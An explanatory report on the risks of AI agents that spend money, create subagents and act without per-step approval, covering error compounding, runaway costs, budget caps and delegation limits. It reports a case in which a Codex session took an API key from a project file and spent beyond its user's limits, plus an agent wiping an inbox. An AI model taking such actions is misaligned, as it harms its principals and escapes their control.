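# Risks of AI agents that spend, delegate and end work without approval of each step

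## What does an agent decide when its principal sets only the goal?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools and reading the result. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. While a chatbot answers one question and waits for the next, an agent told to "find out why the website is slow and fix it" may work for hours, running programs, changing files, spending money and starting other agents.

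The cautious way to use such a system is per-step approval, in which a person must accept each consequential action before it happens. The principal keeps every decision but has to stay at the keyboard, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. So people increasingly set only the goal and let the agent choose the steps. They get more done, sometimes a great deal more, but the agent then makes decisions about money, what to give up on and what to delete.

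### One request, step by step

*How the agent loop works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows a programmer's small request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", from start to finish. The file contains code, and the tests are short programs that check whether that code works correctly.

1. The harness, which is the program around the model that carries out its actions and applies permissions, sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, a message in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. Here the call is to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output: three failures.
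2. The model calls for the contents of two files, the code and its tests, and the harness returns them.
3. The model calls for an edit to auth.ts and then for another test run. All three tests pass.
4. The model writes a sentence to the programmer and calls no tool. The harness treats a reply without a tool call as the end.

The programmer wrote six words. The model chose the rest, including the judgement that the fault lay in the code and not in the tests. (Deleting the three tests would also have left nothing failing.)

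*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, runs on the same loop. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and providers measure and bill its use by the token. On each pass, the harness sends the model the whole history so far. This history grows with every tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The model no longer receives any detail that the shorter version omits. A run is everything that an agent and the agents it creates do between receiving the goal and stopping.

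How much an agent does without asking depends partly on how its harness is configured, so the same model can need approval for every step in one office and work unattended all night in another. Anthropic's harness can let a tool run freely, block it, or ask a person for approval. After a refusal, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also places the approval checkpoints that govern an agent's autonomy in the harness.

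### Four kinds of decision

The test-fixing run ends after four passes, and little can go wrong in it. Anthropic's page also mentions a request with no natural end, "improve this codebase". By default, the harness doesn't limit the number of passes or the cost. An agent given such a goal has to answer four kinds of question itself.

One thing the agent decides is how many resources to use. If a test gives an unclear result, the agent can accept it, repeat the test fifty times or rent a bigger machine, and the principal pays for whichever it picks.

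An agent can also create other agents, called subagents, to do part of its work. Anthropic's harness includes a tool that starts them. An agent asked to compare 40 suppliers might read their websites one after another, or start 40 subagents and collect their answers.

The agent also decides which lines of work to abandon. A line of work is any experiment, approach, task or running job that the agent pursues towards the goal, and most goals allow more of these than anyone has the resources to finish. Suppose an agent is trying two designs for a forecasting program and stops one after three hours because it looks worse. That decision may well be right, but the principal will probably never find out how well the abandoned design would have performed.

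Finally, some actions are irreversible steps, which are impossible to undo or far harder to undo than to take. Examples include sending an email and deleting the only copy of a file. The open-source agent OpenClaw wiped the inbox of Meta's director of AI alignment, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026) mentions in passing.

A single action can involve all four. An agent that shuts down a long job to free a machine for two new subagents has allocated a resource, created agents and ended a line of work. If nobody had saved the job's partial results, the agent has also destroyed them.

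### How acceptable steps add up to a bad run

An agent can overspend through purchases that are each reasonable. A reviewer would have no reason to refuse a single two-dollar test run, but three thousand of them cost six thousand dollars. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents, makes the general point that unattended systems accumulate risk that no single step reveals.

Rare mistakes accumulate too. Suppose that each step carries a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake and that the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one serious mistake in 400 steps is then

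$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{400} \approx 0.33.$$

If each step carries an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake, a 1,000-step run has a 63% chance of at least one. The chance per step would have to fall to about one in 7,800 to keep the risk for a 400-step run to 5%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at a 1% error rate per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

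The 33% figure assumes that mistakes are independent, and in real agents they are not. For one thing, mistakes cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that in models' written reasoning, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. For a given average error rate, clustering makes the 33% too high, because the same number of mistakes falls in fewer runs. Suppose 100 runs of 400 steps contain 40 serious mistakes. Scattered independently, the mistakes would spoil about 33 runs, but if they came in bunches of ten, they would spoil at most four, each with at least ten mistakes.

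Agents also do better on whole tasks than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed the individual parts 94.9% of the time. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of full chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of that gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier parts it depended on. The rest plausibly arises because a model that copes with the early parts of a task also tends to cope with the later ones. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* set out the hypothesis that the chance of failure is constant at every moment, as in radioactive decay. The philosopher Toby Ord has since changed his position, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he now thinks that the chance of failure falls as the task proceeds.

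The formula also leaves out an agent's ability to notice and repair its own mistakes, which can matter a great deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three states. A clean run becomes contaminated with some probability at each step. A contaminated run then either recovers, with probability $r$ per step, or fails permanently, with probability $b$, so it recovers before it fails with probability $r/(r+b)$. If $b$ is 5%, half the contaminated runs recover when $r$ is 5%, and nine in ten recover when $r$ is 45%.

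*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes from failed runs in software engineering and computer use, and found that agents rarely caught and corrected the first one. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Because the sample includes only failures, it is weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves in runs that end well. But a principal who checks only the last step of a failed run will usually miss the problem. If a step is irreversible, $r$ is close to zero however promptly the agent notices the mistake.

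*The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful starting assumption but not an established law. The realistic alternative, according to the paper, is that some runs go fine while others derail badly, and there is no reliable way yet to predict which. The 33% figure is best read as a reason to worry about long runs, because as a forecast for any particular agent it could be far too high or too low.

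### How much people delegate now

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's usage records to measure delegation to Codex. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. In the week before June 11, 2026, 63.9% of users with personal accounts and 67.4% of those with organisational accounts never had two agents working at the same time, and most of the others never had more than two. Only 10.7% of OpenAI's staff ran just one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more working at once at some point in the week.

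Requests grew faster in size than in number. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more; in May 2026, 25.6% did. These figures count requests whether or not the agent completed the task. A language model estimated the times from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact. Even so, a twelvefold rise in five months is hard to attribute to measurement error.

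In October, OpenAI's researchers ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per person per calendar day, 11 times the figure for May, and two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working at once at peak times, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). But people often still do more than set the goal. The company's September report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks worth four to eight hours of human work. Its November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March.

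### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The largest run that a company has described in any detail shows what delegation can achieve. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians could not determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on this and other famous open problems. About 88 hours later, a group of around 10,000 agents had proved that such a flow can break down. Producing a version of the proof that a computer could check line by line took another 17 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the work on that problem involved 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. Company executives put the cost at "millions of dollars", according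 to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Nobody could have approved those steps one at a time. The messages alone came at about 8.5 a second. At ten seconds per message, one person working without sleep would have needed more than ten months to review them, and keeping pace would have taken about 85 people. Ten seconds is also too short to judge a step in new mathematics, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Agents can reach such rates without working on a Millennium Prize problem. Three people working on OpenClaw had about 100 Codex agents, which made 7.6 million requests in 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware, an average of nearly three a second.

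Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* described the agents as working largely autonomously, which is fair for the individual steps. The agents did the mathematics, but people made the large decisions, including how much to spend and which lines of work to end. OpenAI's researchers chose which versions of the problem each group would attack. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the researchers moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. They also had Codex gather the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on.

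Mistakes could do little harm in this case for two reasons. A proof can be checked at the end, whatever route led to it, so a wrong turn by one agent wasted only tokens. The agents also worked in isolation and under monitoring, where there was little they could damage. An agent with access to a company's live database and bank account has neither protection. If it deletes a table while working, a correct final result does not restore the data.

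### The principal–agent problem

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one person acts through another, which they call the principal–agent problem. The agent in their research is a human being, such as an employee, a lawyer or the manager of somebody else's firm. The agent's interests differ from the principal's, and the agent knows more. Some of what the principal can't see is the agent's behavior, which economists call hidden action. For example, an owner who sees that sales fell cannot tell whether the manager slacked or the market turned. The agent may also have hidden information, as when a mechanic knows whether a car needs a repair and the customer does not. The usual remedies are pay that depends on results, audits, reputation and the threat of dismissal.

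Both gaps, hidden action and hidden information, reappear with AI agents. Actions are hidden even when a harness records every tool call, because there are too many for the principal to review. Hidden information takes a more familiar form. After a long run, the agent's history contains hundreds of files and several abandoned attempts, while the principal has only a closing message of a few lines.

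Unlike an employee, an AI agent has no salary to cut and no career to protect, so a contract that rewards good results gives the principal no leverage over it. Economists usually worry that employees will work too little, because effort is a burden to them. An AI agent bears none of that burden, and overspending is at least as natural a failure for it as idleness. An agent can also be copied a hundred times in an afternoon, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, so a second copy is a weaker check than a second person.

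The most basic difference from a human agent may be that an AI agent can cause harm without having any interest of its own. A new employee told to "clear some space on the shared drive" would normally ask before deleting last year's accounts, because anyone who has worked in an office knows what accounts are for and who gets blamed if they are lost. The instruction doesn't include that knowledge, so an AI agent that follows it faithfully can still delete the accounts.

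## How do agents overspend money and compute?

An agent can fail to notice when further effort is no longer worth the money. If a bookkeeper's software fails on one record, the bookkeeper will try again, perhaps restart the program, and then ask someone for help. An agent may keep retrying instead, and every attempt costs money.

### Retry loops

An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests from one program to another) in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security firm.

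Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the case with more detail. A financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to force a correction, though nobody had attacked it.

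The figures imply at least four calls a second at an average of $3.33 each. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill explains why the calls cost so much. Sending a long history with every attempt may be part of the reason.

Retrying is often right, because many faults are temporary. Suppose that nine in ten failures come from a brief network fault, in which case each retry works half the time, and that one in ten comes from something permanent, such as a corrupt record. After $n$ failed retries, the chance that the fault is permanent is

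$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{n}}.$$

Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of being permanent, and each retry has a 50% chance of clearing a temporary one. The chance that the fault is permanent rises to 78% after five failed retries and 99% after ten, so a bookkeeper who gives up after a few attempts is roughly right. A harness can apply the same rule by stopping an agent after five identical failures, although a simple counter won't catch an agent that varies its attempts slightly each time.

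A loop can also run without any error. SC Media reports a simulation by the security company Forcepoint in which a research agent consulted a source that an attacker had tampered with. Every answer from the source included a padded list of "related topics", and the agent's instructions told it to investigate related items, so it always had more to look up. With no limits, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second version made one call, for $0.02. It had a cap on calls, a limit on how far it could follow related topics, and a circuit breaker that ended the run when tasks multiplied too fast.

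The 500-to-1 contrast is weak evidence about real agents. Forcepoint chose both the 500-call ceiling and the price per call for the demonstration, used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and has not seen this attack in the real world. The one-call agent is also a poor comparison, because an agent that stops after one call has done little research. The simulation does show that an agent can overspend while following its instructions correctly at every step.

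### Rereading a growing history

Because the harness sends the model the whole history on each pass, a long run gets more expensive per step as it goes on. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads everything before it. Turn $k$ then involves reading $2{,}000k$ tokens, and a run of $n$ turns reads

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 2{,}000k = 1{,}000\,n(n+1)$$

tokens in total. That comes to 10.1 million tokens for 100 turns and 40.2 million for 200. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the reading, although the second hundred turns may achieve no more than the first.

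SC Media quotes a steeper example from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, in which the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by the hundredth. If the cost rose linearly, the session would cost about $25. No single request looks unusual, so a limit on the size or price of individual requests never triggers.

Caching makes a big difference to the bill. The provider keeps the results of processing the earlier text and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. Suppose that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that everything except the newest 2,000 tokens comes from the cache:

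| Turns | Tokens read | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.55 million | 0.35 million |
| 100 | 10.1 million | 1.19 million |
| 200 | 40.2 million | 4.38 million |

Caching cuts the bill by almost 90%, but doubling the run from 100 to 200 turns still multiplies it by 3.7. Providers also discard cached text after a while, and a change near the beginning of the history makes everything after it count as new.

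Shortening the history reduces the number of tokens the agent reads on each turn. If the harness replaces the first 100 turns with a 10,000-token summary, the agent reads about 11.1 million tokens over the next 100 turns instead of 30.1 million. However, the summary leaves out detail, and the shortening can go wrong. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of overspending by agents, includes two reports of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, getting stuck in a loop of compacting its history. In one of them, the user spent $235 in four days.

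### Paying to wait

Much of an agent's work involves starting a slow job, such as a long calculation, and waiting for it to finish. An agent that checks a three-hour job every minute makes 180 checks, and 179 of them show only that the job is still running. If the agent's history holds 100,000 tokens, the model reads 18 million tokens over those checks, more than in the whole 100-turn run above. Checking every half hour would reduce this to 600,000 tokens. Better still, the harness can call the model just once, when the job finishes.

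Rented machines also cost money while idle. If an agent starts a $4-an-hour machine at six on Friday evening and leaves it running, the bill will reach $248 by eight on Monday morning. The agent's run may have ended long before then, leaving no agent to notice that the machine is still on.

### A key within reach

The costs described so far come from services that the principal meant the agent to use. An agent can also find a way to spend that nobody anticipated. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, documents such a case in unusual detail.

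In mid-July 2026, dev112 divided a large job of analysing images and videos among ten sessions of OpenAI's Codex. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has a fixed price and a usage limit. dev112 told each session to keep working until its batch was complete. The brief also prohibited some actions, including using the ChatGPT website. It didn't mention OpenAI's metered service, which charges by the token, because dev112 didn't plan to use it.

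By dev112's account, one session reached the subscription limit and then wrote programs that called the metered service directly. They used a key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge, from a configuration file belonging to dev112's own app. The session had gone up several folders to the top of the project to get the key, though dev112 first wrote that the file was in the session's working folder. The session tested whether it could reach OpenAI's servers, and wrote the program for the next batch while the first answers were pending. Its programs could also use Google's Gemini models, and Google charged for that use too. The session's share of the Google charges is unknown because the app used the same Gemini key.

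On July 19, the programs made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost roughly $453. Automatic top-ups charged dev112's card three times, for $329.25 in total. Spending for July came to $812.47, although dev112 had set a spending limit of $600 for the organisation.

Codex's own log contained none of this traffic because separate programs, started by the session, made the calls. Codex itself had only run a script. The charges were discovered on the billing page.

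This is one user's account, but it is well documented with billing exports, invoices and extracts from the session transcript. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that scripts that read a key and call the metered service incur separate charges. The company later wrote that it was reviewing the case internally, and closed the thread.

The order of events is less certain than the bill. According to the line numbers dev112 cites, the programs' code and the messages about pending answers appear early in the saved transcript, and the subscription-limit message appears at the very end. dev112's order could still be right, because the session may have hit the limit, resumed and hit it again. But if the session turned to the metered service before its quota ran out, the limit did not prompt the switch, and an instruction about what to do on reaching the limit might not have helped.

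In dev112's experience, Claude Code had always asked before spending money, and dev112 had come to expect this of agents in general. Whatever made the Codex session continue, it was able to spend because it had the key. Another forum user said the problem was that access to a billable credential had in effect become authority to spend. Companies usually set a limit and some rules when they give an employee a payment card, but a key in a configuration file typically comes with neither, and any program that can read the file can use the key to spend money.

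### What Khan's catalogue covers

Khan's catalogue of June 2026 lists 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026, so it is better suited than any single case to showing whether these mechanisms recur. Khan started with projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Each project needed at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either a setting to limit cost or tokens, or a fault report with runaway spending in its title. This left 21 projects, mostly frameworks (ready-made software for building agents).

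Khan then searched their fault reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. An entry needed a stated loss or multiplication of tokens, a specific mechanism, or an acknowledgement of the problem by the project's maintainers. Besides the 63 confirmed overruns, the catalogue has 28 gaps that maintainers had acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 entries, including those that are not overruns, into eight mechanisms:

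| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users cannot see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature in the framework | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to many agents at once | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that multiply cost | 6 | 2 |

The entries vary widely in scale. The largest confirmed loss was about $2,150, for a single user. In one framework, a component that observed the agent's work sent up to two million tokens to a model in one call, which made the monitoring itself expensive. In another case, a single image encoded as text was enough to fill the model's context 31 times over.

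To check the coding, a second person labelled the entries independently. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of entries on which the raters agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the type of case, the raters agreed 89.4% of the time, against about 35% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.84. For the mechanism, kappa was only 0.44. The raters identified hidden costs and media costs fairly reliably, but the boundaries between the other mechanisms blurred. A retry loop also makes the context grow, for example, so a reasonable person could file it under either. The position of retry loops at the top of the table therefore deserves little weight.

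The raters' strong agreement, a kappa of 0.84, was on four labels: a fault that the framework had fixed, an unfixed fault, a maintainer's statement and a feature request. The count of 63 confirmed overruns comes from a separate grouping by Khan, so the kappa does not directly measure how reliable that count is.

Khan emphasises that the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had reports of overspending, and nobody knows how many runs had no overrun. As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found candidate cases in 12. That is decent evidence that the problem extends beyond the original sample, though only one person coded these cases. The check still can't give a rate per run, because a project with one overrun in a million runs counts the same as one with an overrun in every ten.

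Khan also found no case of a framework preventing an overrun before any user paid for it. Fault reports would rarely contain such a case, since people seldom report a loss that didn't happen. The speed of repairs is more informative. Maintainers fixed several of the faults within a day or two, so the problem was often easy to solve once a user had lost money to it.

### Limits that only notify

A hard cap stops spending when it is reached, whereas an alert only reports that it has been reached. A "limit" on a settings page can be either. In July, dev112's $600 limit had alerts at 80% and 100%, and spending continued past both. The limit may have only sent notifications, but there may be another explanation, because the screenshot of the limit was taken after the month ended and dev112 could not see how OpenAI implements the setting.

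Alerts help when an agent overspends slowly. If it wastes $20 a day, an email that somebody reads the next morning keeps the loss small. But the accounting agent was spending at least $833 a minute, so if a manager had stopped it ten minutes after seeing an alert, it would have spent more than $8,000 in that time. A $500 hard cap would have stopped it within the first 40 seconds, after about 150 calls of average cost.

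Even if the $600 monthly cap had worked, it would have let through at least $240 of the Codex session's $453, because the month's other spending came to about $360. To limit what one run can spend, the cap has to apply to that run or to a key that only that run uses.

### Reserving the cost before the call

Some caps check the total after each call and refuse the next one if the total is too high. They can overshoot, because the call that crosses the line has already happened. Khan's software checks beforehand, in four steps:

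1. It estimates the most that the next call could cost. The length of the input is known, and the request states a maximum length for the output, so the estimate is the price of both together plus a safety margin.
2. It reserves that amount by subtracting it from the remaining budget. (If several agents draw on one budget, the check and the subtraction have to happen as a single operation.)
3. If the remaining budget is smaller than the estimate, it refuses the call before anything goes to the provider.
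4. When the call finishes, it compares the reservation with the cost that the provider reports and returns the difference to the budget. If the call fails, it treats the whole reservation as spent.

At every moment, then, with a cap of $B$, reservations $r_i$ and actual costs $c_i$,

$$\sum_{\text{finished}} c_i + \sum_{\text{in progress}} r_i \le B.$$

Provided no call costs more than its reservation, total spending cannot exceed the cap.

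Khan tested this on a retry loop with a cap of two cents. Khan's software never exceeded the cap in 30 runs, while five other arrangements exceeded it in all 30. Three of the five limited the number of steps, which is a poor substitute for limiting dollars. In related tests with a cap of about half a cent, step limits let spending reach as much as 1,395% of the cap. The other two tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call. The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had minimized the randomness of the model's answers, so they are closer to one observation than 30. Khan's software also had no violations in a further 160 runs, most of them with more randomness.

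A two-cent cap makes reserving money before each call look more useful than it would with a larger budget, because a single call uses much of the cap. With a cap of $100 and calls of 20 cents, an agent that makes one call at a time and checks its spending afterwards would overshoot by at most 20 cents. Reserving matters more when single calls are expensive or many run at once. It also doesn't require special software, since a four-line Python counter did as well as Khan's 1,180 lines on tasks with one agent.

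The method reserves more money than calls usually cost, because a safe estimate has to be high. Khan's default reserves 6.2 times the actual cost on average, and 2.5 times for the median call. An estimator that learns from earlier calls lowers the median to 2.1 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first makes the reservation nearly exact, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Reserving more than a call spends matters more when many calls are open at once. An agent that makes 20-cent calls one after another, and reserves $1.20 for each, stops when less than $1.20 of its budget is left, which few people would mind on a $100 budget. Forty such calls in parallel reserve $48 to spend $8, so some may be refused even when the budget could easily cover them all. The method also ties up working capital for companies that pay in advance. Khan estimates that a business that spends $500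 a day on 1,000 sessions would need to set aside $3,000 a day under the default.

Hidden reasoning is a more serious weakness. Many current models reason at length before they answer. The provider charges for those reasoning tokens but may not show them, and according to Khan, the maximum output length in the request does not limit them. If a call reserves enough for 1,000 tokens of output and the model first reasons for 20,000, the guarantee fails. Khan found that first attempts to allow for reasoning could be wrong by a factor of ten. For such models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own settings for how much a model may reason, with the reservation as a backup. This gap matters because the most capable agents, for which people would most like a guarantee, tend to use reasoning models.

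A cap also has no effect on calls that bypass it. A budget inside Codex's harness would not have stopped dev112's session, because its programs contacted OpenAI and Google directly. A cap enforced on the provider's servers would catch such calls, but OpenAI's cap would not cover spending at Google. Users can address this by creating a separate capped key at each provider and keeping all other keys where the agent cannot read them. A prepaid account with automatic top-ups turned off gives similar protection without any programming.

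### When the stop does the damage

Suppose an agent has a budget of $100 for a calculation that needs $110, and it saves no intermediate results. Stopping it at $100 wastes all the money spent, while letting it finish would exceed the budget by $10. A hard stop can do more damage if it interrupts a database update after the agent has removed money from one account but before it has added it to the other.

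The risk of losing work when a cap stops a run is a good reason to design the stop carefully, but a weak reason to have no cap. As an invented example, suppose that one run in 1,000 goes out of control and costs $50,000. Without a cap, that adds an average of $50 to the cost of every run. A cap that wrongly stops one run in 20, destroying $100 of work each time, adds an average of $5. If a runaway could cost only $200, the cap would cost more than it saved. But losses from an uncapped run have no built-in limit, while the work lost to a stop is usually worth about what the run has spent so far.

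The loss can also be much smaller than the whole budget. An agent that saves its results every half hour loses at most half an hour of work. The harness can reserve the last tenth of the budget for finishing. At 90%, it refuses new work and instructs the agent to save its results and record where it stopped, and at 100% it refuses everything. Changes that must happen together can go into a single database transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. The harness can also enforce the cap without deleting machines or files. It can refuse to start anything new, let a nearly finished job continue under a small separate allowance, and prompt the principal to decide whether to raise the cap.

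Existing software often handles it badly when an agent reaches a cap. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, who said of agents that run out of permitted turns, "We don't have anything amazing here right now". Until that improves, principals have to build an orderly shutdown themselves and test it by setting a cap so small that the agent will reach it.

A cap can also cut off other services that share the agent's key. dev112's session and live app used the same Gemini key, so a hard cap on that key could have taken the app offline for its customers. If the app and the agent had used separate keys, a cap on the agent's key would have stopped only the agent.

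## What changes when an agent can create other agents?

Once an agent can create subagents, one request can grow into a run with hundreds of agents. Each spends the principal's money and may hold every permission the principal gave the first agent. The orchestrator is the agent that creates the subagents, assigns their tasks and collects their results.

### How an orchestrator divides a task

OpenAI's guide to its multi-agent feature uses the example of reviewing a proposed change to a program:

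1. The request asks for three reviewers: one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests.
2. The orchestrator calls a tool that creates a subagent and gives it a task. It does this three times, and each subagent gets its own loop and its own history.
3. The subagents work at the same time. The orchestrator can wait for them, send them messages, give them more work or interrupt them.
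4. The subagents report what they found. The orchestrator removes duplicates, reconciles conflicting findings and writes a single review.

Here the programmer chose how to divide the work, but often the orchestrator does. In Anthropic's harness, the model decides when to create subagents and how many, and Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. Codex by default instructs its model not to create subagents unless the user asks, but its "proactive" setting lets the model delegate whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, blames that setting for a reported "token explosion" and advises against using it without a budget.

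Very little text passes between the agents. In Anthropic's harness, a subagent normally starts with a fresh history, and the orchestrator gives it only a written task. The subagent sends back only its final message. It may read 60 files and return one paragraph, which the orchestrator may shorten further before the principal sees it.

### When several agents do better than one

Much of the benefit comes from keeping the histories separate. OpenAI warns in *Subagents*, a guide for Codex users, that a conversation can become less reliable as test logs, error messages and exploratory notes pile up in it. If subagents read the logs and return summaries, the orchestrator's history contains mostly requirements and decisions.

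Subagents also save time when their tasks are independent, as in the earlier example of comparing 40 suppliers. If each website takes six minutes, one agent needs four hours, while 20 subagents working at once need 12 minutes, plus the time to combine their answers.

OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before, when the task is small, or when several agents would be changing the same thing. Suppose one subagent renames a function while another writes code that uses the old name. Each subagent's work passes its own tests, but the combined program fails. Reid and colleagues' report is about failures like this, which arise from the interaction between agents. Anthropic's harness can give each subagent a separate copy of the files (*A harness for every task*), but somebody still has to merge the copies.

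Dividing work among subagents can save tokens if the total number of turns stays the same. With the earlier assumption of 2,000 new tokens per turn, one agent reads 40.2 million tokens over 200 turns. Four subagents that work for 50 turns each read 10.2 million between them, because their histories stay shorter. But the total number of turns usually grows. Four subagents may each spend 20 turns learning how the same program is organized, and an orchestrator that can try ten approaches at once may try all ten. OpenAI tells Codex users to expect runs with subagents to use more tokens than comparable runs with one agent.

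One user describes a much worse experience in *Codex with agents is consuming a massive amount of credits*. The user reports that agents consumed over 20,000 credits and a whole weekly allowance in one day, whereas usage without agents had lasted the month, and thought the agents had added very little. OpenAI, by contrast, describes "ultra", which coordinates several agents in parallel, as the highest-capability setting of its GPT-5.6 model. The complaint is decent evidence that delegation can be expensive but weak evidence that it is useless, because the user didn't run the same task both ways. The Navier–Stokes proof isn't a clean comparison either, because we can't tell how much of the success came from dividing the work and how much from using 130 billion tokens.

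A principal with a recurring task can find out more cheaply by giving the same ten examples to a single agent and to an orchestrator, then comparing the results and costs.

### Five, 25, 125

If every agent creates five others, the first layer has five subagents, the second has 25 and the third has 125, which makes 155 in total. In general, if each agent creates $b$ others and there are $d$ layers, the number of subagents is

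$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b\,(b^d - 1)}{b - 1}.$$

With five layers instead of three, the total is 3,905. Harnesses offer limits on depth (the number of layers), on concurrency (how many subagents run at once) and on total spending, and these have very different effects. Suppose that each subagent works for ten minutes and costs $2:

| Limit | Subagents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 155 | $310 |
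| Two layers | 30 | $60 |
| One layer | 5 | $10 |
| Three layers, 20 subagents at a time | 155, in at least eight rounds | $310 |
| Three layers, $100 in total | about 50 | $100 |

Limiting depth works well here because most of the subagents are in the last layer. However, it doesn't limit how many subagents one orchestrator creates directly, so an orchestrator allowed only a single layer could still create 500.

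If new subagents can replace those that finish, a concurrency limit mainly slows the run. It gives a person more time to step in, since 20 subagents spend $4 a minute and 125 would spend $25. But an orchestrator that keeps 20 subagents running throughout an eight-hour night still uses 960 subagents in total and spends $1,920. The limit can also change what the agents do. When a run reaches it, Anthropic's harness rejects the request for another subagent and returns the reason to the model, which can then do the work itself, wait or try again.

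Only the spending limit controls the bill whatever shape the tree takes, but the money may run out before the results are combined. In the example, $100 could pay for the first two layers and 20 subagents of the third, with nothing left for combining their results. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, suggests letting agents delegate freely but giving them a low token budget, so that the orchestrator has to combine whatever is finished when the budget runs out. That works only if the orchestrator can still write an answer after the budget runs out. Anthropic's harness ends the run with an error when spending reaches the cap, so an orchestrator there would need to start combining results earlier.

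The default limits vary a lot between products:

| Product | Layers of subagents | Running at once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's multi-agent API (beta) | no fixed limit | 3 |
| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | 6 |
| Anthropic's harness | 3 | 20 |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 per agent, plus an overall limit |

The Codex figures come from the *Subagents* setup page, where OpenAI advises users to keep the one-layer limit unless they specifically need more. The OpenClaw figures come from OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports the defaults in Anthropic's documentation and points out that the 20 places are for the whole tree, not for each parent.

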